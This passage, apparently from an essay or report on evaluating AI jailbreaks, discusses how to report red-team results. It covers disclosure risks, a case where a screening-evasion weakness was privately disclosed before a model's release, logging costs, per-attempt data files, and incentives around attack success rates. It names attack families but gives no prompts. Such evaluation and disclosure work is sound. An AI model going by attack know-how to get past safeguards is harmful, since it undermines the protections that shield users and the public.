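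### What disclosure costs

The most serious objection to full reporting is that a detailed account of a successful attack can help people repeat it. Barnett and Thiergart account for this risk by proposing that developers publish their assumptions unless doing so would alert malicious actors to new threats.

Most of the checklist gives an attacker little help, because the number of goals, the judge's error rates, the confidence bound and the stopping rule contain no usable attack. Evaluators can also publish success rates for broad families of attack, such as persuasion or encodings, without releasing any prompts. The sensitive part is usually the text of the attacks that worked, and sometimes the method behind them.

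If the details of an attack are withheld from the public, someone independent should still be able to repeat it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the screening-evasion test. The model came out on November 17, and SecureBio described the weakness publicly on December 2. Private disclosure here got the problem fixed before release, and the public still learned about it. Private disclosure works less well if the developer decides what the auditor may publish, so the two should agree on what can be published before testing starts.

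Keeping detailed logs also takes resources. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it's often infeasible to correct a badly defined rate afterwards unless the researchers logged their experiments in great detail. Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't sufficient. Text takes up little storage, though: the Generation Exploitation study's 392 responses to each of 100 requests would fill roughly 70 megabytes if each response had 300 words. Agent logs are much larger, and the main expense is probably removing private data, restricting access to harmful answers and paying people to label them.

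A much smaller file, with one row per attempt, would solve many problems. Each row would contain codes for the goal and the attack, the attempt number, the configuration, the model that answered and the judge's verdict. For 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, that is 8,000 rows with no harmful text. Anyone could use the file to recalculate the success rate per attempt, the share of scenarios broken and the union coverage of several attacks. Auditors would still need the responses to check the judge's verdicts.

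Finally, few people read long caveats. The Fable 5.1 card has more than 200 pages, and its discussion of prompt injection starts on page 81. Stating the most important conditions in the same sentence as the rate works better than putting them in an appendix. These conditions vary by study but usually include the attack, the number of attempts and the safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* fits the target models, the number of requests, the families of attack and the judges' voting rule into the first two sentences of its abstract.

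Developers will still have a reason to avoid thorough testing, however well they word their reports. A company that commissions a strong attacker may have to publish an attack success rate of 57%, while a competitor with a weak attacker can advertise one below 1%. Anthropic says it will use the stronger Shade attacker as its main coding benchmark from now on, and some customers will probably notice only that its reported rates went up. Buyers can reduce this problem by asking every supplier for results against the same attacker with the same number of attempts, and by treating a missing result as unknown instead of assuming it would have been low.
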